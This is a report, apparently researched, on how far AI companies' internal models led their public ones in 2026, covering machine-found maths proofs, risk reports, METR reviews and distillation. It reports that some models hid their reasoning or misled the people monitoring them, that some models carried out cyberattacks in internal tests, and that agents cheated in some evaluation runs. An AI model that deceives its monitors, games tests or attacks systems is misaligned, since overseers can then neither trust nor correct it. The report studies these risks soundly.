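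The largest results came in the autumn. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In October, it released hundreds of smaller results and a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

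On 2 December, Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The same day, Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts statistical patterns in number theory. Google used an internal version of Gemini 4. Customers could already use other versions of that model, so Google's result is weaker evidence of a gap between internal and public models.

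| Result | Published in 2026 | Model | Human role | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 20 May | New general-purpose OpenAI model | Chose a set of problems | Unclear |
| Ten older problems | By 1 August | Internal version of Astra | Chose the problems | Under $2,000 each |
| Zeros of the zeta function | 10 August | Research version of Claude | Set the challenge | Sixty agent launches |
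| Navier–Stokes | 8 September | OpenAI model stronger than Astra | Steered groups of agents | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours |
| Hundreds of problems | 6 October | Internal OpenAI model | Mostly wrote one prompt each | Very roughly $100 to $1,000 each |
| Quantum Yang–Mills | 26 October | Internal OpenAI model | Unclear | Unclear |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Internal Claude models | Guided the work for months | Unclear |
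| Invariant subspaces | 2 December | Internal Anthropic model | Confirmed the argument | Unclear |
| Case of Cohen–Lenstra | 2 December | Internal version of Gemini 4 | A mathematician guided the agents | A team of agents, size unclear |

### Did OpenAI need a better model or just more agents?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI's proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the model used for the proof as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". OpenAI had been training this model since 28 August and began using it on 1 September, so its staff already had a better model when Astra was released two days later.

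OpenAI also used a great deal of computing power. It first assigned groups of agents to all the Clay Institute's open Millennium Prize Problems and to some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours. They showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can produce infinite speeds even with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.

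The agents produced about 130 billion tokens of output on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. OpenAI's executives also put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Very few customers could have spent that much on one problem, so customers' failure to solve it with public models is weak evidence that those models could not.

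The Euler result is better evidence of a strong model because it took far fewer agent-hours. A hundred agents working for 50 hours amount to 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents working for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes would amount to 880,000. If the Euler agents produced tokens at the same average rate as the Navier–Stokes agents, their work would have cost about $40,000 at Astra's prices, which a university research group could afford.

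A simple formula shows how extra attempts can make up for a weaker model. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.1%, a customer who tries once will almost certainly fail, but a company that tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of success. A model with p = 0.01% would need 10,000 attempts for the same chance. Outsiders who see only the finished proof can't tell which model found it. The formula doesn't fit the Navier–Stokes run exactly, because those agents shared ideas, but the same ambiguity applies to it.

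One way to separate the two explanations is to run several models on the same problem with the same budget. OpenAI did part of this after the unit distance result by measuring how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing power.

The October results are the strongest evidence that the model itself had improved. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to "an internal frontier model" and links to the Navier–Stokes announcement, which suggests that this was the model behind that announcement or a later version of it. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said it got most of the results by giving a single prompt to a single agent. On average, each result took as much computing power as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced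 math*, estimate very roughly that this computing power was worth $100 to $1,000, and conclude that OpenAI cannot have used swarms of 10,000 agents this time.

Many mathematicians could have spent $1,000 on Astra in September, yet these problems were still open in October. That suggests Astra could not easily solve them but doesn't prove it, because Astra had been out for only a month and few people would have tried it on thousands of problems.

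### How much did human experts contribute?

The people running the Navier–Stokes agents made several useful decisions, though they did not need to supply the proof. They told separate groups of agents to try to prove or disprove the statement, under different versions of the problem. When the Euler solution made Navier–Stokes look like the most promising target, they moved agents to it. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that succeeded.

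OpenAI started the project because of a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. The rumour turned out to concern Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had been working on similar fluid equations. OpenAI denies seeing their work before they published it, but it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. The rumour could also have helped by persuading OpenAI that the effort was worth millions of dollars.

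Human guidance mattered more for the Riemann hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's mostly single-prompt results. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. In that account, Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a comparable setting for the real problem. Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end, and made dozens of suggestions that Alpöge found astonishing.

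Alpöge works for Anthropic and might be inclined to give Claude generous credit, but nobody doubts that the pair succeeded. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct a day after its release. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check on the university's servers and also found no errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

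Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the mathematician Steven Strogatz called Alpöge and Claude "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Anthropic's failed attempt in August gives a little evidence of how capable Claude was. In that attempt, Claude coordinated its own agents, and Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* lists sixty launches. About three months later, Alpöge and Claude had the full proof.

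A newer model may have made the difference, but other things had changed too. Alpöge supplied expert guidance. Alpöge's timeline also begins with a result that OpenAI published on 6 October, on a method related to the one in the final proof. Anthropic therefore probably benefited from a rival's unreleased model. Alpöge and Claude finished 41 days later, on 16 November.

### How many problems did the models fail to solve?

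Companies rarely announce their failures, and Willison pointed out in August that OpenAI had not revealed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. The model was very reliable if the company had tried only ten problems, but its success rate was 1% if the company had tried a thousand.

OpenAI's October release is more informative, because outsiders know roughly how many problems the company tried. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 (9%). OpenAI counted 63% of those as fully solved, which is about 6% of the 4,000. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, so the rate seems to depend heavily on which problems the company picks. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired another 14, which is normal for new mathematics.

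The low success rate also raises OpenAI's cost per published result. If failed attempts used as much computing power as successful ones, that cost was nearly 11 times the average for one attempt, or very roughly $1,000 to $11,000, which is still cheap for a new theorem.

Mathematicians tested AlphaEvolve, a Google system, on 67 problems and reported all their failures as well as their successes, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). AlphaEvolve improved on the best earlier solution for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and did worse on eight. Readers can learn more about a system from this full record than from 23 separate announcements of success.

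Companies may also pick problems that suit AI. A counterexample is often hard to find but easy to check, so a model can try many candidates until one works. Only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) were counterexamples, so computing power and luck in searching for them could explain only a minority of the results. djbinder found a similar share among the 300 most-discussed open problems, where counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

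The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest result to explain by selection. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that it was reasonable to ask whether earlier famous problems had just turned out to be easy for AI. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis decades in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so Anthropic did not pick it afterwards from a long list of successes. Even so, Anthropic did not succeed on its first try, since the attempt in August failed.

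### What have people done with public models?

Alpöge and Buckmaster's earlier work on fluids is the closest comparison for Navier–Stokes. According to Willison, they worked with Claude and Codex for almost a year, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and made their breakthrough on 15 August. Sol was publicly available by then. They proved that the Euler equations and several related fluid equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, called this "a remarkable achievement". The proof builds on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa and includes a lot of work by AI.

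About three weeks later, OpenAI's agents solved the harder version of the Euler problem, which has no outside force, in about 50 hours. The experts using mostly public tools had come close to the internal model's result but had needed much more of their own time. The comparison isn't perfect, because Alpöge works at Anthropic and may have used unreleased versions of Claude.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster also published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds with no outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. They used AI heavily for this too. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that they built an approximate solution by computer and then proved that an exact one lies nearby, which was one of the routes experts had expected to work. He specifies an internal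 model only for the Riemann proof, so it is unclear how much of the fluid work needed one.

Public models have also produced major discoveries. By July 2026, mathematicians were studying a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, that someone had found with Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general sale in June. The counterexample came two months or less after OpenAI's unreleased model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The two problems are too different for a precise comparison, but the Jacobian result makes it hard to argue that only internal models could solve famous open problems that summer.

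Asking a public model to prove a result again after publication is an unfair test, because the model may find the proof online, and even knowing that a conjecture is false saves it from trying to prove it. For example, Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof within two days of its release, but the models were working from Alpöge's code, and the guide still left thirteen steps unproved. A better test would give each model the same unsolved problems, prompts and budget. OpenAI has made this difficult for outsiders by publishing the prompts for only ten of its October results.

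### How long was the lag?

The clearest figure is for Astra, because OpenAI later released the model. OpenAI had solved the ten problems with an internal version by 1 August and released Astra on 3 September, at first to selected organisations. If the August version was about as capable as the released one, the calendar lag on release day was at least 33 days. The lag was longer if OpenAI solved the problems before it announced the solutions.

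The Jacobian counterexample suggests a lag of two months or less for the unit distance model, assuming the two problems were about equally hard for AI, which nobody has shown. The IMO suggests a lag of between a few days and a little over four months. From these cases, a lag of one to four months in mathematics seems more likely than one of six months or a year.

The lag for the model behind the Navier–Stokes and October results is harder to estimate. Its work in September shows that OpenAI had it by then, but OpenAI may have had it earlier, and outsiders would also need to know when a public model first became as good. Later versions of Astra may have caught up, and a customer's failure to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by spending a few thousand dollars on them would not rule that out.

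Outsiders also had little warning of what internal models could do. In the autumn of 2026, professional forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The forecasters may also have misjudged public models, so their surprise is only weak evidence that internal models were far ahead.

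A lead in mathematics may not extend to other work either. Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Developers can check proofs automatically and train a model on millions of them, but they have no automatic test for a wedding plan. The gap between internal and public models could therefore be wider in mathematics than in most of the work customers pay for.

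## What have reports, leaks and outside evaluators revealed about models in internal use?

In August 2026, Anthropic revealed that its staff relied on a model, Model 2, that no customer could use. Its risk report compared Model 2 with Claude Mythos 5 on the same tests, which let outsiders estimate the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models at that time. Earlier disclosures, such as the March leak about Mythos Preview, had given them much less information.

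### Three unreleased models at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling dangerous AI abilities. It added the reports in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It publishes a new one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

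On 15 July, the cut-off date for the August report, Model 2 was Anthropic's most capable model. The company called it a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's judgement that Model 2 was stronger than Mythos 5 in some areas, weaker in others and "overall slightly more capable".

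Model 1, the experimental model that Anthropic rated roughly equal to Mythos 5, mattered much less, although SiliconANGLE described both models as successors to Mythos 5.

Claude Opus 5 was also still unreleased on 15 July. Anthropic put it on general sale before the end of the month, so staff were probably already using late snapshots. A count of Anthropic's unreleased models that day would have included Opus 5, which was about to launch, and an experiment that few people used, but only Model 2 put staff clearly ahead of the public.

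That lead was recent. Anthropic called Mythos 5 "the most capable model we have ever trained" in its system card on 9 June. Within 36 days, staff were using a better one. Anthropic may have been counting only finished models, in which case Model 2 could already have been in training in June.

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before wide internal use and first deployed it only where controls were better. Such reviews are much shorter than those before a public launch and rely mostly on tests of older checkpoints, so staff can start using a model well before anyone has fully tested that version. The short review is sensible if the aim is to keep research moving, but it also gives staff a head start over customers, who have to wait for the longer one.

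Anthropic uses models already on general sale, rather than its best model, for some internal work. The programs that check staff's AI use for bad behaviour run on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 also reviews code changes. Anthropic may prefer these models because they are cheaper to run on large volumes of text or because it knows their weaknesses better.

### How far ahead was Model 2?

The answer depends on the test. The table shows the three models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's index of general capability, and on CoBench, a test of research work at Anthropic.

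| Model | AECI | CoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 162.8 | 62.8% |

On general ability, Model 2 looks like an ordinary next step. Its lead of 1.5 points on the AECI equals about a month of progress, according to Mowshowitz. Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year on its own index gives a similar 1.3 months, although the two indexes are not directly comparable. At that rate, the 2.4 points between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 equal two months of progress, and Anthropic announced the two models two months apart.

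The estimate is uncertain because the Mythos scores have wide margins of error. Some of that uncertainty affects all the scores in the same way and cancels out when they are compared, but a true lead of zero or three months would still be hard to rule out.

Model 2's improvement over Mythos 5 appears larger on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff ran into and solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of the problems and Mythos 5 on 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%, so Model 2 closed more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5 and that level.

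This lead cannot be converted into months without a normal rate of progress on CoBench, and the score fell by 4.5 points between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The fall may reflect a real weakness in Mythos 5 or just chance. If chance can move a score by 4.5 points, it could also account for part of Model 2's 12.5-point lead, though probably not all of it.

Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage against any other model. Model 2's true lead over Mythos Preview may therefore be smaller than the 8 points in the table.

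Mowshowitz suspects that the AECI understates Model 2's capabilities, because Anthropic may not have trained a wide range of general skills into a model meant for internal work. This would explain why Model 2 was worse than Mythos 5 in some areas but much better at diagnosing research problems. Mowshowitz also infers from Anthropic's comparison with the jump to Mythos Preview that Model 2 was several releases ahead for internal purposes. That inference is weaker, because Anthropic wrote only that the new step was smaller than that very large jump, and it could have been much smaller.

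Anthropic's tests may also be missing some of the improvement. In a passage that Axios quotes, the company wrote that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". For that reason, it was less confident than in earlier reports that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress.

Customers could buy Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, on 15 July. The gap between Anthropic's internal and public models was therefore about a month in general ability and probably more in AI research. For some research tasks, the practical gap was larger than the scores suggest, because Anthropic's safeguards redirect requests about building frontier AI models from Fable 5 to a weaker Opus model, and staff had no reason to accept that restriction on their own work.

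### Did Anthropic withhold Model 2 because it was dangerous?

The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's AI incident database, states that Anthropic would not release Model 2 "due to increased concerns over AI misalignment and cybersecurity risks".

Anthropic gave a different explanation, telling Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it does not intend to release. In the report, Anthropic did raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", but it attributed this to recent cybersecurity incidents. The OECD summary seems to wrongly present two separate announcements in the same document as cause and effect. OpenAI had also warned about Astra's hacking ability a week earlier, which may have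 made the mistake easier to believe.

In its explanation, Anthropic describes what kind of model Model 2 is but gives no reason for keeping it internal. Mowshowitz considers whether Model 2 is too specialised to sell, whether it is too dangerous, and whether Anthropic does not want to help its competitors. Mowshowitz adds that relatively few customers had adopted Fable 5, which would make another expensive model less attractive to launch.

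Danger seems one of the less likely reasons Anthropic didn't release the model. The company had just released Fable 5 with safeguards for its riskiest abilities and could have tried the same with a model only slightly more capable. A launch would also have required weeks of testing and product work for a lead of 1.5 points, which lasts less than six weeks at the usual rate of progress. It may have made more sense to put that work into the next model.

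Incidents have revealed other unreleased models. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, and SiliconANGLE reports that one of them was unreleased. OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face also revealed an unnamed internal model. Outsiders learn from such cases that a model exists and what it did on one occasion, but they learn little about its general ability, because a model may succeed in an attack through persistence or a badly configured test environment.

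### What outside reviewers could check

After reading the private version of the August report, METR considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by another METR team, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. The team did not get wider access to the company's information. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

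By contrast, Anthropic heavily redacted the study of research acceleration, for which METR had much deeper access. The two cases suggest that a reviewer with deep access can check far more than one who sees only a company's own report, but also learns more secrets that can't be published, so readers have to take more of the conclusions on trust.

Both reviews appeared more than two months after the report. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request outside reviews, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report.

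### METR's access to four companies

On 19 May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how staff used the models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

In that summary, METR does not name the models or estimate how far ahead of public ones they were. Mythos Preview is an obvious candidate for the Anthropic model, since staff there had an early version from 24 February, but only if METR's access came late enough to include it. The other three companies' models are harder to identify.

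According to METR, the models could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. Examples include finding security flaws, making programs run faster and rewriting existing software. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

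The models did much worse when they needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of how an opponent would react. METR based these conclusions on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR found that agents had cheated in some runs that at first looked successful, so raw success rates would have overstated the models' abilities.

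This pattern fits the results in mathematics, where internal models have been most impressive on work that a computer can check. But these capabilities alone don't show how far internal models are ahead of public ones. A public model might also have managed a project that takes an expert several weeks. To measure the lead, METR would need to set the same tasks to the best public models from the same weeks, and the *Progress Report* contains no such comparison.

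METR learned enough about each company's most capable model to conclude that, like public reasoning models, none could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This makes a large hidden breakthrough less likely, at least in early 2026. A company could still have had a better model of the same kind, but METR found no sign of a radically different design for reasoning.

The findings were at least seven weeks old when METR published them, and the information in Anthropic's August report was 30 days old when it came out. These delays are about as long as the lead the documents might reveal, so by the time outsiders read about an internal model, a public one may be nearly as good. Opus 5 went on sale between the date the August report covers and the date it was published.

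### Do staff think the newest models are unsafe to release?

In November, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a much larger gap. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely.

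According to the sources, researchers had found the models difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

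More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, so the account is unlikely to be invented or to come from a single disgruntled employee. However, Mills does not say how many sources came from each company or supported each claim. The sources include people outside the companies, and someone can be familiar with a debate without having used the models. "Many employees" could mean a few dozen safety researchers or a large share of the staff.

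The claim about power is the vaguest. The article gives no model names, test scores or dates for it, and instead cites published successes such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Those successes come from a field where internal models may be unusually far ahead. OpenAI's own statement in September that it had a model "significantly more capable" than Astra is better evidence, because it was public and referred to a particular model.

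In the replies Mills quotes, the two companies neither disputed the story nor confirmed the size of the gap. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security.

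Anthropic's reply shows that keeping a model internal stops customers from misusing it but offers little protection if nobody can control it. A company that took the risk of losing control seriously would also have to restrict its own use, as OpenAI did with Astra in August.

The sources may also have had mixed motives. Worried people are more likely to speak to a reporter, and some may have hoped to pressure their executives. Both companies' leaders were publicly calling for limits on the pace of AI development, and alarming stories about internal models help that case. Employees who own shares might gain if investors believe their company has a secret lead. But investors would also worry about a company that cannot sell its best products, so the story is hard to explain as simple promotion.

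There is some evidence for these claims on the record. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". In November, Anthropic paused general releases to give itself time to improve its classifiers, which mainly prevent misuse by customers. The pause therefore supports the claim that releases were getting harder more than the claim that the models were out of control.

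METR found in early 2026 that the best models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, while the sources in November described models that showed less of their work. Both accounts could be true, because the companies had trained several new models in the meantime.

The article's headline went further than its contents. It described models "too powerful to ever release", although some of the insiders thought researchers could solve the control problem. Other outlets repeated the story. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) retold it the same day without adding sources, so it is not independent confirmation.

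The article is good evidence of a serious disagreement inside both companies. It is weak evidence of how large the gap is, and "far more powerful" does not correspond to a particular number of months.

### Which companies reveal the most?

Anthropic has published the most useful figures. OpenAI has disclosed internal models mainly in connection with events such as a security incident, a safety warning or a mathematical result. The other developers have disclosed much less.

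| Developer | Main public evidence about its unreleased models | Took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Scores and uses of Model 2; date of first wide internal use of Mythos Preview | Yes |
| OpenAI | Warnings about Astra before release; a stronger model used for mathematics | Yes |
| Google | An internal version of Gemini 4 used for mathematics | Yes |
| Meta | METR's findings, which do not single it out | Yes |
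| xAI | An agreement on testing by the US government | No |
| Chinese developers | Very little | No |

Google and Meta deserve some credit for giving METR access. But because METR's summary combines its findings from four companies, readers cannot tell whether Meta's best internal model was close to Anthropic's or far behind it.

Outsiders know even less about xAI. US officials may learn a lot about its models before release through the company's agreement with the government, but the public does not automatically see the results. Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. If so, xAI may have nobody whose job is to write a document like Anthropic's risk report.

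Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, so outsiders can study those models more closely than any closed one. But outsiders can't tell from the weights what else a developer has trained, including whether its staff use a better model than the one it released.

These differences make companies hard to compare. Anthropic may appear to have the most powerful hidden models partly because it describes them, while a company that publishes nothing appears to have none. Openness can also attract suspicion. Anthropic volunteered information about Model 2 and then faced claims that it was hiding a dangerous model, while competitors that stayed silent about their internal models avoided such claims.

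## Why are some large models used as teachers and not sold?

A large model can be too expensive to sell and still be worth training, because its developer can use it to improve a smaller, cheaper one. In this process, called distillation, the large model is the teacher and the smaller one is the student. Customers get some of the teacher's ability through the student. Distillation is common, but there is good public evidence for only a few unreleased teachers. The best documented is Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was a disappointment.

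In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, explains how the method began. Google's researchers had 300 million images and got much better results by training about 50 specialist models, each on certain kinds of images, such as mammals or indoor scenes. Running 50 models for every user was impractical, so Dean and two colleagues found a way to transfer the specialists' combined ability to a single model. Today the teacher is usually one much larger model.

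### How does a student learn from a teacher?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Ordinary training text shows a student model only which token came next, while a teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens would have been reasonable. In a simplified example, the text so far is "She poured the milk into the" and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Teacher at T = 2 | Student at T = 2 |
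|---|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 70% | 50% | 54% | 42% |
| bowl | 25% | 20% | 32% | 26% |
| river | 5% | 30% | 14% | 32% |

Training adjusts the student to reduce this loss:

loss = T² × Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

pᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i, and qᵢ is the student's. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Each model calculates a raw score for every word and divides it by T, the temperature, before converting the scores to probabilities. A higher T makes the probabilities more even, which gives less likely words more influence on training. The factor T² keeps the adjustments to the student at roughly the same size when T changes.

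With T = 1, the loss is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.2) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.3), or about 0.20. Training reduces it by raising the student's probabilities for "glass" and "bowl" and lowering its probability for "river". If the student had instead learned from a text that continued with "glass", training would have lowered the probability of "bowl" too, although it is a sensible word that the student already underrates. With T = 2, the divergence is about 0.085 and the loss about 0.34.

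A model chooses among many thousands of tokens at each step, so storing all the teacher's probabilities for a large training set takes a lot of space. Google therefore keeps only a limited number, k, of them per step when it trains its smaller Gemini models, according to the Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Developers can also train the smaller model on both the teacher's probabilities and the token that actually came next. Meta did this for Llama 4, changing the balance between the two during training.

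A simpler method is to have the teacher write answers and train the student on the good ones. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works for programming. A model invents tasks and writes several solutions to each, and the developer keeps the solutions that pass the tests. Where no automatic test exists, another model can judge the solutions, and a better judge produces better training data. The method uses a lot of computing power because the developer throws away much of what the teacher writes.

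The training examples can include the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service*, which is in early access, trains Gemini 2.5 Flash on the final answers and "raw thoughts" of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A student trained only on a teacher's writing may struggle after its own mistakes, because the teacher's text rarely contains those mistakes or shows how to recover from them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token. A common score is ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave the token. In the example, "glass" would score +0.34, "bowl" +0.22 and "river" −1.79, so the student would quickly learn to avoid "river". The teacher has to run again for each new batch of attempts, but scoring a text is faster than writing one.

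### When is it cheaper to teach than to sell?

A developer pays for a teacher's work once per training example, but pays to run a public model every time a customer uses it. Meta's Llama 4 teacher, Behemoth, uses 288 billion parameters for each token, while its student Maverick uses 17 billion. Meta's training data for Llama 4 came to more than 30 trillion tokens.

As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter to process a token and about six to train on it. At that rate, training Behemoth on 30 trillion tokens would take 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* gives a similar figure, 5 × 10²⁵.

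Suppose a company has already trained Behemoth. It can sell Behemoth itself, or it can train Maverick on Behemoth's probabilities and sell Maverick.

| Item | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training Maverick on 30 trillion tokens | 3.06 × 10²⁴ |
| Running Behemoth once over those tokens | 1.73 × 10²⁵ |
| Extra cost of each token served by Behemoth instead of Maverick | 5.42 × 10¹¹ |

The break-even point is the sum of the first two costs divided by the third, or about 37.5 trillion tokens. If customers use more than that, using the large model as a teacher is cheaper than selling it. According to Shao, Google's programming interfaces handled about 22 billion tokens a minute in mid-2026, or about 32 trillion a day. At that volume, the company would break even after about 28 hours. A small developer that served 100 billion tokens a day would need just over a year, and by then both models would probably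 be out of date.

Meta further reduced the compute needed for distillation by training the student on probabilities that Behemoth was already producing during its own training. If this eliminated all the compute needed to run the teacher separately, the break-even point would fall to 5.6 trillion tokens, or about four hours of Google's traffic.

Writing examples takes much less compute than supplying probabilities for an entire training set. If a developer wants 10 billion tokens of good examples and keeps only a tenth of what the teacher writes, the teacher must write 100 billion tokens. Google's interfaces handle that many in under five minutes, though customers send many of those tokens, and these take less compute to process than the ones a model writes.

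The calculation leaves out the cost of training Behemoth, because the company pays it either way. If the company never sells Behemoth, the student and any internal uses have to be valuable enough to justify that cost. Training Behemoth took about as many operations as serving 1,500 trillion tokens with Maverick, which is 48 days of Google's traffic. A company with a very popular product can afford that, especially if one teacher can improve several students.

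A developer has reason to sell a large model if customers will pay for its better performance, even if a smaller model costs less to run. Google, for example, sells its larger Pro models and also distils them into its smaller Flash models. Withholding a large model makes most sense when it is only a little better than its student. Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash.

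A small model can also be good enough for demanding work. On DeepSWE, which tests how well models modify existing software, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each passed about 74% of runs. Flash took more steps and wrote more tokens, but it cost an average of $2.36 per task, compared with $11.84 for Opus 5. A developer whose student model performs this well at such a low cost may find few buyers for the larger model that taught it.

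### Keeping rivals from copying the best model

Rivals can distil a public model too, by asking it many questions and training on the answers. Patel and colleagues write that many open-source and Chinese developers caught up quickly because they trained on data from GPT-4. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* describes Chinese developers as a growing group of Astra customers who want to extract its abilities.

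If a company sells only the student, rivals can't copy the teacher directly. The company also keeps access to the teacher's full probabilities and reasoning, which rivals usually can't get through a commercial service. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), one researcher said that developers would hold back large models because of both cost and the risk of distillation.

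Companies sometimes sell a model even though they fear distillation. Anthropic sold Fable 5 with classifiers that look for distillation attempts, and OpenAI sold Astra despite demand from Chinese developers. The companies may have decided that the revenue was worth the risk, or that their safeguards would make copying slow and expensive. None of the best-known unreleased teacher models was clearly withheld to prevent copying.

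### Llama 4 Behemoth

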